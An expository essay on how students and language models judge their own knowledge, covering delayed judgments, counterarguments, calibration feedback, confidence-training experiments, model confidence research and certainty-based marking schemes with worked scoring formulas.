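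Telling students what kind of test to expect tended to make their self-judgments most accurate, although it gives them no additional evidence about what they know. Griffin and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, told some students to expect questions about details and others to expect questions that required inferences, and gave both groups sample questions. A third group knew only that there would be tests. Students who expected questions about details, or did not know what to expect, predicted their scores on memory questions better than their scores on inference questions. It seems students tend to judge how well they know a text by what they remember of it, unless someone tells them the test will require more than memory.

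### Doing first what the test will demand

These findings support the idea that learners judge themselves more accurately after first doing what the test will demand. Recalling "tree" when shown "ocean" helps them judge whether they will recall it later, but summarizing a chapter is more helpful for judging whether they can answer questions about its argument. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, people who had overrated their understanding of zippers and toilets lowered their ratings after trying to write an explanation.

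The principle also fits the results of Thiede and Dunlosky's *Delaying Students' Metacognitive Monitoring Improves Their Accuracy in Predicting Their Recognition Performance*. Delaying their judgments helped students predict both whether they would recall a word and whether they would recognize it, but they predicted recall better. A student who cannot recall a word may still pick it out of a list, so her failure to recall it is weaker evidence that she will fail a multiple-choice question than that she will fail a recall test.

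Practicing recall while studying can make later judgments even more accurate. Hughes and colleagues had 85 sixth graders study word pairs and then either reread them, invent a word linking each pair, or take a practice test that showed the right answer after each question. All of them judged their memory five minutes later. The practice test led to more accurate judgments than rereading did, both for these students and for college students in a second experiment. Inventing a linking word helped only the college students. In *When Memory and Metamemory Align*, Hughes and Thomas (2022) proposed that such study techniques work by making useful evidence in long-term memory easier to retrieve.

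Waiting does not always make self-judgments more accurate. A 2024 meta-analysis included two studies of timing in problem solving (Baars and colleagues, 2018; Double and Birney, 2018), and the effect of waiting was negative. A student who has just worked through an equation has already done what she will have to do on the test, and she remembers where she got stuck. If she judges herself the next day by rereading the question without solving it again, she has probably forgotten some of that evidence without gaining any more. This explanation is speculative, and two studies cannot establish how timing affects problem solving in general. But it suggests that a teacher should ask for the judgment right after a student solves a problem on her own, or have her solve another one first.

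### Looking for reasons to be wrong

A student can also improve her judgment of an answer she has already chosen by looking for evidence against it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. In the first experiment, participants wrote down reasons for and against each answer before choosing one, and their confidence matched their accuracy better than when they answered without listing reasons.

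In the second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote a reason in favor of it, a reason against it, or one of each. Calibration clearly improved only in the group that wrote just a reason against their answer. Writing a reason in favor had little effect, presumably because people had already thought of one when they chose.

Asking a student for a counterargument makes her look for reasons her answer might be wrong. If she believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, she might remember that the largest city in the United States is not its capital. That doesn't tell her the answer is Canberra, but it is a reason to rate her confidence at 70% instead of 95%. Recalling the answer again would not have the same effect, because on Koriat's self-consistency account, a second attempt is likely to bring to mind the same considerations that made her sure the first time. Asking for a counterargument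 works only if she knows something that counts against her answer, so it will do little for a student who has learned a mistaken rule and nothing that conflicts with it.

### Asking a language model before or after it answers

Developers can ask a language model for its confidence before it answers, just after, or after it has written out a long chain of reasoning. Knowing what text the model is working from at that point (its context) helps in comparing its confidence with a student's judgment.

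Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested the first two in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In one set of experiments, they trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. To create the training examples, the researchers sampled many answers to each question and recorded how many were correct. The predicted chance of a correct answer rose, as it should, when the researchers added a relevant document or a useful hint to the context.

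Like judgments of learning, these predictions come before the test. But a student who judges after a delay usually tries to recall the material first, while these models wrote no trial answer before predicting. They had learned from a large record of their own successes and failures which kinds of question they tended to get right. This is closer to a student using her past exam results.

For the other method, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer, then showed it the question and answer together and measured the probability it gave to the answer being true. A similar arrangement, in which students could see both words of a pair, worked badly for them. This one worked fairly well for the models, and better for larger ones. The results probably differ because the student has to predict whether she will produce a word without help, which seeing the word doesn't test. The model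 has to decide whether the answer in front of it is correct, and it can often check that by reading.

Research from 2026 suggests that answering also leaves evidence inside the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traced the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Information about confidence built up from the words of the answer, collected just after the answer ended, and later fed into the stated rating, so the model did not work out its confidence from scratch when asked for it. This is the closest counterpart to a student's attempt at recall, since both attempts produce evidence about whether they succeeded.

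Answering first can nevertheless make a model too confident. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models how confident they were about questions and only afterwards, in a separate prompt, asked for the answers. This reduced overconfidence compared with asking for both at once. The result mainly concerns calibration, while the delayed-judgment effect in students mainly concerns discrimination, so the two findings need not conflict. A model that has not yet answered may give lower confidence ratings without being any better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

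### Judging in a fresh context

A developer can also hide a model's earlier answer from it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) compared models that could see their first choice with models that could not. Seeing it made the models more confident in that choice and less likely to change it. Researchers can't run quite the same experiment on students, because students remember their answers.

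*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that giving an answer first can lead a model to make further errors. The researchers asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain number was prime. The models often answered wrongly straight away and then supported the answer with a false claim, such as an incorrect factorization. When the researchers presented such claims separately, GPT-4 recognized 87% of its own errors, and the weaker ChatGPT model of the time recognized 67%.

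Starting a fresh context is therefore partly like clearing a student's short-term memory, because both can remove a misleading source of confidence, which for the model is its earlier answer. But a student's memories also fade while she waits, so what she can still recall is evidence of how well she learned it. A model's stored knowledge does not fade with time, so a fresh context cannot show which knowledge will last.

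The new prompt's content also matters. If it includes the question and the old answer, the model is checking someone's work, like a student reading with the solution in front of her. If it includes only the question and the model has to answer again, the task is much closer to prompting a student with "ocean–?". Such an experiment also avoids the self-fulfilling prediction that Spellman and Bjork described, because answering a question in one context does not strengthen the knowledge the model uses in the next. The problem returns within a single context, since a model that has already written an answer is more likely to repeat it.

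### Reasoning at length and answering several times

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and the evidence is mixed on whether this preparation makes their self-judgments more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) compared six such models with similar models that do not reason at length, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and their calibration improved as they reasoned. The benefit came largely from exploring alternatives and going back over earlier steps. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei et al., 2025) found that reasoning models were typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that deeper reasoning made the overconfidence worse.

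The experiments used different models and questions, so they need not conflict. The findings of Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest another reason the results might differ. Longer reasoning should not help if the added text only supports an answer the model has already reached. Reasoning that tries a second method or looks for a counterexample does what their participants did when they wrote a reason against their choice. When this helps, it plausibly helps models and people in the same way, by turning up evidence that the first attempt left out.

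A model can also answer the question several times before judging an answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models evaluated a proposed answer better after seeing several other answers they had sampled. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that asking a model for several possible answers made its stated confidence more accurate. In both cases the model has the alternatives in its context when it judges, so the method resembles asking a student what else the answer might be.

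Developers often use repeated answers in another way, by having a separate program count how many agree, as Ghosh and colleagues did. The model itself makes no judgment. This is more like a teacher asking a student the same question ten times and noting how often her answer changes. Counting cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Asking the model to argue against its answer could help in that case, provided it has also learned something that conflicts with the error.

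## Do prediction exercises and feedback teach students to judge themselves?

A student who predicts her exam scores can compare each prediction with the grade she later gets. If her predictions are consistently 15 points too high, she can subtract 15 from the next one. She can do this using only her past prediction errors, without recalling or explaining the material, which would give her new evidence about what she knows.

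Most students do not correct their overconfidence on their own. *Even after Thirteen Class Exams, Students Are Still Overconfident* (Foster, Was and colleagues, 2017) describes an educational psychology course in which students predicted their scores on 13 exams. The students overestimated their scores, and their overconfidence did not decline. Their predictions bore no relation to their previous scores, even though a score on one exam was a nearly unbiased guide to the score on the next. A student who predicted her last score each time would sometimes have guessed too high and sometimes too low, but she would have shown little overconfidence overall.

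Karaca, Geraci and colleagues (2022) tested whether students would become less sure of their predictions even if they kept predicting too high. Over a semester, neither the students' calibration nor their confidence changed.

### Adding instruction, rewards and feedback

Teaching students about self-assessment may not be enough either. In research published in 2000, Hacker and colleagues made accurate self-assessment a major theme of a course with three exams, and gave students practice tests. The Learning Scientists' *Can Students Accurately Evaluate their own Test Performance?* reports that the weakest students remained too optimistic, and that students who did badly on the first exam did not study more for the second.

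Miller and Geraci (2011), in *Training Metacognition in the Classroom*, offered college students extra credit for accurate predictions in two semester-long studies. In the first, students got the incentive but very little feedback, and neither their predictions nor their exam scores improved. In the second, the feedback was more concrete, and the low-performing students began to predict their scores more accurately. A reward gives students a reason to predict well but doesn't show them whether they have been guessing too high or too low. Because Miller and Geraci tested the more concrete feedback in a separate study, differences between the classes could also have contributed to the improvement.

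A laboratory comparison of five methods had a similar result. Conspicuous feedback and a lecture warning about overconfidence produced significant improvements, while incentives, reflection and reviewing did not. Dewey, Hite and colleagues combined the two successful methods in an introductory psychology course with 261 students. One group heard a warning lecture and, after exams, received detailed feedback and questions to reflect on. Its self-judgments improved more than a control group's.

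A chemistry course at the University of Utah went further, with weekly quizzes and feedback that showed each student which topics they were struggling with. By the final exam, students' predictions of their scores were about right or slightly too low. The course combined so many methods that it is hard to tell which helped. Weekly quizzes give students practice in judging themselves, but they also teach chemistry and show students what to expect on the exam.

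The evidence on weak students is mixed. They are the most overconfident, so they have the most room to improve, and Miller and Geraci found that they gained the most from concrete feedback. But Hacker and colleagues found no such gain, and *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* also reports persistent overconfidence.

Some apparent gains among weak students may also come from chance changes in their exam scores rather than better self-judgment. A student who does unusually badly on the first exam will probably do better on the second. If she predicts 80 both times and her score rises from 55 to 65, her error falls from 25 points to 15, although she has learned nothing about herself. This is less of a problem for Miller and Geraci's second study, where exam scores did not improve, which suggests that the weak students changed their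 predictions. Dewey and colleagues could compare their students with a control group, whose scores should have changed by chance in the same way.

### Predicting the grade one wants

Students may ignore their past scores partly because they base their predictions on the grade they hope for. In *Unskilled and unaware in the classroom*, Serra and DeMarree (2016) asked 485 psychology students in the last two weeks of a semester which grade they realistically wanted on the final exam and which grade they expected.

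| Score on the final exam | Students | Grade wanted | Grade predicted | Actual grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 71 | 90.0 | 84.2 | 58.4 |
| 70–79 | 114 | 89.9 | 84.9 | 75.4 |
| 80–89 | 168 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 84.1 |
| 90–100 | 132 | 93.5 | 90.9 | 94.2 |

The weakest group scored 36 points below the strongest but predicted scores only 7 points lower. Almost everyone wanted a grade of around 90, and the predictions stayed close to that. Among students with the same score, predictions were 0.76 points higher for each extra point in the grade they wanted. Among students who wanted the same grade, predictions were only 0.11 points higher for each extra point they scored.

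Serra and DeMarree also asked students to predict their grade for the whole course, most of which they could have worked out from marks they already had. These predictions followed actual grades more closely than the exam predictions did, rising 0.22 points for each point of the actual grade, but they still depended much more on the grades students wanted. Students who finished the course with less than 70 overestimated their course grade by 14 points on average, while those who scored below 70 on the final exam had overestimated their exam grade by 26.

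These correlations do not prove that wanting a high grade causes a high prediction. A student who expects a 75 may not think she could "realistically" want a 95, so her expectations may shape what she says she wants. Serra and DeMarree describe an experiment by Soderstrom and McCabe that gives better evidence of cause. People studied word pairs and only afterwards learned how many points each pair would be worth on the test. The experimenters had assigned the points at random, and they had no effect on what people remembered. Yet people predicted that they would remember the more valuable pairs better.

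Young children show a similar bias. They often overestimate how well they will do on a task, even when they remember doing badly at it. But in some experiments they predicted another child's performance much more accurately, so they could use past scores as evidence, at least when judging someone else.

Taking the exam does not remove the bias. Students in Serra and DeMarree's second study estimated their grades right after finishing the exam, and students in the third did so on four exams over a semester. The grades they wanted still influenced their estimates. This may explain why feedback has to be concrete to work. A student who wants a 90 and gets a 70 can blame a bad day and predict 90 again. That is harder if a teacher shows her that she overestimated each of her last four scores by about 20 points.

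### Judging again, seeing the answer and seeing the error

Suppose a student predicts she will get eight out of ten questions right on a quiz, and she gets five. Her teacher could ask her for another prediction next week. He could instead show her the right answers, so she learns which five questions she missed and why. Or he could give her calibration feedback by telling her that her prediction was three too high. Many classroom exercises mix these methods, although they teach different things.

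Making more predictions seems to help little by itself. In several experiments, students judged their understanding of texts more often during practice, but their judgments on the later test improved only where they had also received feedback on their practice judgments.

Showing students the right answers can make their later judgments more accurate. A beginner usually checks her work against her own idea of a correct answer, which is often wrong. Seeing the correct answer gives her an external standard and also teaches her the subject, much as the training packet did for the weakest students in Kruger and Dunning's experiment. A student who learns why her answer was wrong may recognize the same mistake next time, which would improve her discrimination as well as her calibration.

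Calibration feedback has also worked in several experiments. In the second experiment of Callender and colleagues (2016), for example, students who received feedback on the accuracy of their judgments judged themselves more accurately on a later test than students who did not. A student who gets a single figure for the whole quiz can learn only whether to raise or lower her predictions in general. With more detailed feedback, she might learn that she was right on 95% of the answers she was sure of and 40% of those she called "probably right". She could then correct her predictions at each level separately, but she would still have no new way to tell apart two answers that felt equally certain.

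In principle, a student who has predicted her exam grade can work out her error once she sees the actual grade, without any other calibration feedback. Foster and colleagues' students could have done this 12 times before their last exam. Calibration feedback may help mainly by calculating the error for students and drawing their attention to it.

### How large are the gains?

The 2024 meta-analysis that found a negative effect of changing the timing of judgments also estimated how well other methods improve students' judgments of their own problem solving. It combined 35 studies of tasks such as mathematics, science and logical reasoning problems. Each study compared a group that received help with a control group, and measured how far students' judgments were from their performance. Help improved accuracy by an average of 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37), so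 the average student who received it would judge herself more accurately than about 60% of the control group.

The true effects varied widely around the average, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.28. If they follow a bell curve, roughly one in five is zero or negative. The methods worked better in laboratories than in classrooms, and better for judgments made after solving a problem than for predictions. They worked less well for secondary-school students than for younger children or adults, perhaps because motivation at school tends to fall during adolescence.

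External standards led to a significant improvement. This category included both correct answers and calibration feedback, so the result does not show which works better. Tasks that showed students how well they understood the whole problem also helped, as did support in choosing and checking their strategies. Training students to monitor each step of their work had no significant effect, possibly because it gave them no standard to check the steps against.

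A simple sum shows why that could matter. To add 47 and 38, a student might round them to 50 and 40, get 90, and then subtract 5 to correct for the rounding. If she adds the 5 by mistake, she gets 95. If her teacher has trained her to ask herself whether she has corrected for the rounding, she will truthfully answer yes, which may make her even more confident in her wrong answer. A worked solution that ends in 85 would reveal the mistake.

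However, the analysis gives only limited support for preferring external standards to monitoring training. External standards had a significant effect and monitoring training did not, but the difference between the two was not significant. At least two-thirds of the training studies also took place in secondary schools, where most methods worked less well.

Other meta-analyses have reported different averages. Gutierrez de Blume (2022) found an effect of 0.57, and León and colleagues (2023) found 0.21. Gutierrez de Blume's average is about twice that of the problem-solving studies, but the two aren't directly comparable because he included only programs that taught learning strategies and did not limit the analysis to one type of task. León and colleagues measured how accurately students assessed the quality of their own work and learning process, which is related to, but different from,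 judging whether an answer is right. Like the 2024 analysis, they found that external standards had the largest effects.

Even for the same outcome, an effect in standard deviations depends on how much students differ from one another. A method that reduces the average error by 5 points has an effect of 0.5 in a class where errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, but 0.25 where the standard deviation is 20. The effects of 0.93 for delayed judgments and 0.46 for methods such as summarizing a text are even harder to compare with the other effects, because they mainly concern discrimination.

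### The dispute over training confidence

An exam prediction cannot show whether a student has become better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones. Researchers can measure this in the laboratory by collecting thousands of confidence ratings from each person and keeping the task's difficulty constant. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment of this kind with 61 adults recruited online. On each trial, participants chose the brighter of two images and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The program adjusted the brightness so that everyone was right about 75% of the time.

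Participants trained for eight sessions of 270 trials each and received points after every 27 trials. For 29 participants, the points depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, according to a proper scoring rule (one minus the Brier score). The other 32 earned points for their skill at the task. Everyone also completed a session without feedback before the training and another after it.

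The group that had earned points for its confidence ratings improved its confidence score, while the other group's score fell. The improvement extended to a memory task that participants had not trained on. Metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence ratings separate correct from incorrect answers relative to performance on the task, also rose, but only in the first group.

The confidence score can rise even if insight does not improve. The scoring rule treated the four ratings as probabilities of 0, 33, 67 and 100%. A participant who is right 75% of the time and always chooses a 2 has an expected score of 0.64. If she switches to always choosing a 3, her score rises to 0.81, even though she still rates her right and wrong answers the same. Participants did raise their ratings sharply in the first training session, so the gain in efficiency is the more important result. Carpenter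 and colleagues simulated a general increase in confidence and found that it should have lowered efficiency, which suggests that the gain was real.

In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) gave a different explanation. They pointed out that two other things changed between the first session and the second. One was that participants began to earn rewards, and people tend to report more confidence when they stand to gain money, whether or not they perform better.

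The meaning of the scale also changed. In the first session, participants who had no idea which image was brighter would naturally choose 1, for very low confidence. From the second session on, the scoring rule treated a 1 as certainty of being wrong, and the instructions explained this to the group that earned points for confidence. Because a guess between two images has a 50% chance of being right, it now called for a 2 or a 3, so participants had good reason to raise their ratings. They would then mainly use the top two levels, and two levels may be easier to apply consistently than four. Rouy and colleagues argue that this could increase measured efficiency without improving self-judgment. The simulation had only shifted the existing ratings upward, so it would not have captured a gain in consistency.

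Rouy and colleagues reanalyzed the original data and found that most of the gain had appeared by the second session. After that, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. One comparison of trends over all eight training sessions found only weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

Rouy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 new participants. In every session, participants could earn rewards and a rating of 1 meant a 50% chance of being right. They compared the new participants' change in efficiency with the original control group's. The data were about six times more probable if the training had no effect than if it had one, which by the usual conventions is moderate evidence against an effect.

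This seriously challenges the original claim but does not settle it. The sample was small because Rouy and colleagues had planned to stop collecting data once the evidence reached five to one in either direction, which happened at the first check. They also compared new participants with people from an earlier experiment instead of randomly assigning participants to two groups. The new participants may also have started with higher efficiency, perhaps because of the rewards, which would have left them less room to improve.

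A much larger experiment, which used a different kind of feedback, also found no gain in discrimination. In the first of two experiments in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022), 443 adults looked at grids of letters, decided whether there were more Xs or Os, and rated their confidence. Half of them saw the word "correct" or "wrong" after each of 330 trials. The feedback did not make them better at the task or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

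Feedback did improve a measure of calibration. Among people who received feedback, those who were better at the task tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.27. Without feedback, the correlation was 0.006. Because the confidence ratings from 1 to 4 did not stand for particular probabilities, Haddara and Rahnev could tell that confidence matched skill better across people, but not whether anyone was overconfident. The benefit also did not extend to a similar task with colored circles.

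The second experiment tested whether more practice would improve discrimination. Participants completed 3,500 trials over seven days, and the group with feedback again showed no advantage. Haddara and Rahnev told people whether their answers were right, whereas Carpenter and colleagues scored their confidence. But people who rate their confidence and then learn they were wrong have the information they need to judge the rating.

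These experiments probably mean that feedback can quickly correct a person's general level of confidence but does little to help her tell her right answers from her wrong ones. After enough mistakes, she learns to rate a feeling of near-certainty as a 3 instead of a 4. But to give different ratings to two answers that feel the same, she would need another cue to distinguish them, and being told "wrong" doesn't give her one. Some older experiments reported that feedback improved discrimination, but Carpenter and colleagues note that these lacked a control group with comparable feedback or did not rule out changes in performance on the task itself.

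The results may not hold for schoolwork. Someone judging a grid of Xs and Os can learn little about it that would help her catch her next mistake, but a chemistry student who sees why an answer was wrong can learn to recognize other wrong answers. Feedback in a course may therefore improve discrimination by teaching the subject, even if feedback on a simple visual task does not.

### Giving a language model its own record

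The closest experiment with language models puts a model's past errors in front of it before every new answer, which Foster and colleagues' students failed to do for themselves. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), models played a confidence game of 50 rounds. In each round, the model answered a four-option question from a set designed to attract common misconceptions, stated its confidence, and received points under a proper scoring rule. At 90% confidence, a right answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a right answer earned 60 and a wrong one lost 187. At 25%, the success rate of a random guess, the score was zero either way.

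The researchers turned the game into a text that listed the model's answer, its confidence, the right answer and the points for each round. The text also gave running averages and labeled the model overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They placed this record before each new question and told the model to think step by step. They did not retrain the model, so the record could affect it only while in its context.

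Fang and colleagues tested four models on academic questions, trivia and school mathematics. They also tested the record and the step-by-step instruction separately, which shows what each contributed. The table shows averages over all models and question sets.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.641 | 0.318 |
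| Record of the game | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.658 | 0.288 |
| Instruction to think step by step | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.692 | 0.176 |
| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.677 | 0.166 |

The full method cut calibration error by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of that reduction came from the instruction to think step by step, which alone lowered the error to 0.166. Adding the record accounted for the rest.

Much of the improvement also came from better answers. Without help, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved only 13% of the mathematics problems and had a calibration error of 0.83, so it must have given almost all its answers very high confidence. With the full method it solved 82%, and its calibration error fell to 0.11, mainly because its accuracy rose toward its confidence. A student can likewise make an overconfident prediction come true by studying harder, without becoming a better judge of herself.

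The record itself improved calibration but did not consistently improve discrimination. It lowered calibration error in all four models, with or without step-by-step thinking. Used alone, the record raised AUC in two models and lowered it in the other two. When Fang and colleagues added it to step-by-step thinking, average AUC fell slightly, from 0.692 to 0.677. This resembles Haddara and Rahnev's result, and the reason may be similar. A record of past overconfidence gives the model reason to lower its confidence in general, but contains little information about which of its new answers are wrong.

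The points may matter less than the researchers suggest. They also tried, on two of the models, a scoring rule that adds points for a right answer and subtracts the same number for a wrong one, in proportion to the stated confidence. This rule is not proper, although they describe it that way, because a model with a 60% chance of being right would maximize its expected score by stating the highest confidence allowed. If the models had been learning to maximize their points, the rule should have made them more overconfident. Instead, their calibration error was only about 0.01 higher than with the proper rule. A game of ten rounds also worked about as well as one of 50.

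The models may have responded only to the message that they had often been confident and wrong, much as students respond to a lecture warning them about overconfidence. Researchers could test this by giving a model a one-sentence warning, or the record of a different model with the opposite bias. If a model's own record worked better than the warning, and the other model's record made its calibration worse, the benefit would depend on the details of the record. Neither result would show that the model distinguishes its own record from another model's. To test that, researchers would have to give it two conflicting records, correctly labeled as its own and another model's, and see whether it follows its own.

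## Can a marking scheme reward honest doubt?

Most exams give a student no reason to admit that she doesn't know. If a right answer earns one mark and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, an answer with probability p of being right earns p marks on average, so she should answer every question, however little she knows. A student who knows half the answers on a true-or-false test and guesses the rest can expect to score 75%, and her teacher cannot tell which half she knew.

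Some exams discourage guessing with negative marking, which deducts marks for wrong answers. The standard version deducts 1/(k − 1) of a mark for a wrong answer to a question with k options. With four options, the deduction is a third of a mark, so a blind guess gains 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0 marks on average. But a student who can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance of being right, so her guess gains 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/3) = 1/9 of a mark on average. She should still answer whenever she has even a slight hunch, and if the hunch is right, she gets the same mark as a student who knew the answer.

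### Marks for certainty

In *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, the physiologist Gardner-Medwin described a scheme from University College London (UCL) that teachers now call certainty-based marking. After each answer, a student chooses level 1, 2 or 3 to show how sure she is. A higher level earns her more marks if she is right and loses her more if she is wrong.

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Average mark | When p = 0.5 | When p = 0.9 |
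|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | −1.5 | 2.1 |

If a student has probability p of being right, the average mark at level 1 is p. At level 2, the student gains 2 marks if right and loses 2 if wrong, for an average of 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2. At level 3, the average is 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6. Level 2 overtakes level 1 where 4p − 2 = p, at p = 2/3, or about 67%. Level 3 overtakes level 2 where 9p − 6 = 4p − 2, at p = 80%. A student torn between true and false therefore does best at level 1, and one who is 90% sure does best at level 3.

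This makes the scheme a proper scoring rule, though a coarse one, since it treats 81% and 99% alike.

Certainty-based marking would give different marks to Anna and Ben, who each got seven out of ten answers right. Anna was 70% sure of every answer, so she would choose level 2 throughout and earn 14 − 6 = 8 marks. Ben was 90% sure of his right answers and 60% sure of his wrong ones, so he would choose level 3 for the right answers and level 1 for the wrong ones, and earn 21 marks. A student who got seven right but felt certain of all ten would choose level 3 throughout and earn only 21 − 18 = 3 marks.

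The online learning platform Moodle, which offers the scheme to teachers, reports this difference as a bonus. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* explains that a student gains ten percentage points for each mark by which her average exceeds what she would have earned by giving every answer the same, suitable certainty level. Anna's bonus would be zero because she used a single level. Ben's average of 2.1 is 1.3 above Anna's 0.8, so he would get 13 extra points and finish with 83%.

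### Seventeen medical exams

Gardner-Medwin first tried the scheme on volunteers revising physiology with true-or-false questions. They were right on 56% of their level 1 answers, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each rate fell within the range where that level earns the highest expected mark.

UCL later used certainty-based marking in real exams. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) examined 17 exams from the first two years of the medical course, each with more than 300 students and 250 to 300 true-or-false questions. Reliability, a measure of how consistently an exam ranks students, was 92.4% with certainty-based marks and 88.7% with a simple count of right answers. By the standard formula for the effect of test length, an exam marked by counting right answers would need about 55% more questions to be as reliable.

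Gardner-Medwin also compared students' scores on the odd-numbered questions with their scores on the even-numbered ones. The correlation was 0.859 with certainty-based marks and 0.814 with ordinary marks. In the bottom third of each class, where examiners decide who fails, it was 0.560 with certainty-based marks and 0.428 with ordinary marks.

The data give little sign that scores became more consistent by picking up some other stable trait, such as boldness. If both kinds of mark measured the same ability with different amounts of noise, certainty-based marks on one half of an exam should correlate with ordinary marks on the other half at about √(0.859 × 0.814) = 0.84. The actual correlation was 0.83.

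Most students were right about as often as each level called for. Where they were not, Gardner-Medwin raised their scores before the analysis by moving their answers to the level that fitted their success rate. For example, if a student was right on only 60% of her level 3 answers, he would mark them all at level 1. Correcting for overconfidence raised the score by more than two percentage points on 3.1% of papers, and correcting for underconfidence did so on 18%. The adjustment removes much of the penalty for poor calibration but still rewards students who can tell their reliable answers from their doubtful ones. The gain in reliability was therefore measured under a milder scheme than the table of marks suggests.

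### A scale without steps

Students can often state their confidence more precisely than "unsure", "fairly sure" or "sure", so a three-level scale loses information. Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, let students at Örebro University in Sweden state any whole percentage. A right answer earned the stated confidence x, so a right answer given at 70% earned 0.70 points. They then worked out how many points a wrong answer must lose for students to score best, on average, by reporting their true confidence.

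If a wrong answer earns f(x), a student with a true chance p of being right has an average score of

p·x + (1 − p)·f(x)

For this to be highest when she reports x = p, its slope must be zero at that point, so p + (1 − p)·f′(p) = 0. This gives f′(x) = −x/(1 − x), and integrating gives

f(x) = x + ln(1 − x) + C

Karlsson and Lunander chose the constant C so that students who know nothing and say so score zero on average. With four options, a student then loses 0.36 points for a wrong answer given at 60% confidence, 1.45 at 90% and 3.66 at 99%. At 100% the penalty would be infinite, so they capped it at 5 points.

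In a basic statistics course, 126 students tried this on a 20-question test after a 15-minute introduction. Their rank on the test earned them between one and five points towards their final exam. The median student's average confidence was only about one percentage point above her success rate. Half the students were between 8 percentage points underconfident and 12 overconfident, but one was overconfident by 49.

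The typical student was overconfident when stating high confidence and underconfident when stating low confidence. Random error in the numbers students write down can produce the same pattern, so they may not be misjudging easy and hard questions in opposite ways.

Karlsson and Lunander also estimated how many points each student lost through imperfect calibration. The median loss was 1.1 points, compared with a median score of 4.5, and one student lost nearly 42. These estimates are probably too high, because each rests on 20 answers at most. With so few answers, a well-calibrated student who happened to miss two she had rated at 95% would seem to have lost points through poor calibration.

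### Does the scheme teach or only measure?

Marks for honesty can get a student to report doubts she already has, but marks alone can't help her notice a wrong answer she feels sure of, because a scoring rule gives her no new sign that it is wrong. This fits Miller and Geraci's finding that extra credit for accurate predictions didn't make students' predictions more accurate when they got little feedback.

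If the scheme teaches self-judgment, it most likely does so through feedback. A student who loses six marks on an answer she felt sure of has a strong reason to ask why. At the end of a quiz, Moodle also shows her what percentage she got right at each level of certainty and warns her if she tends to be over- or underconfident. This feedback on her calibration is more detailed than a single exam prediction can provide.

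The UCL results do not show whether this works, because there was no comparison group without practice. The students had practiced with the scheme before their exams and used the levels well. But Gardner-Medwin's revising volunteers were already well calibrated on average, and so were the Örebro students after a 15-minute explanation. Students may have had much of the skill before they used the marking scheme.

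In a controlled study in the Netherlands, *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019) tested whether certainty-based marking affected learning. The 389 participants were first-year students in a cell biology course with 13 computer practice modules. Each student used certainty-based marking in one module, on either chromatin or DNA replication, and the ordinary version of the other. Certainty-based marking made no difference to their exam scores on those topics. When students used it, they did not ask their instructors for help more often, though their conversations lasted about 20 seconds longer.

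This was a weak test of whether the scheme can teach self-judgment. The students used it only once, usually in groups of two or three at a computer, so the ratings often came from a group rather than one student. Only 11 of the 88 exam questions covered the two topics. Most importantly, the exam measured what students knew about cells, not how well they judged their knowledge.

A better experiment would randomly assign students to one of three kinds of marking for a full term of quizzes. The first group would get ordinary marks. The second would rate its certainty in each answer and see its success rate at each level of certainty. The third would do the same, but would also gain or lose marks for its ratings. All three groups would then rate their answers to new questions under the same rules. Comparing the second and third groups would show what the marks add to the feedback. Researchers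 would need to measure discrimination as well as calibration, and allow for differences in knowledge. If the trained groups differed from the first group only in calibration, they might have learned only which numbers to write.

### Caution, fairness and low uptake

The switching points at 67% and 80% assume that a student wants the highest average mark. If she is 85% sure, level 3 is worth 1.65 marks on average and level 2 is worth 1.40, but level 3 also carries a 15% chance of losing six marks. A cautious student may choose level 2 and give up a quarter of a mark on average to avoid that risk. The UCL exams needed corrections for underconfidence far more often than for overconfidence, which fits with such caution, although some students may also have underrated what they knew.

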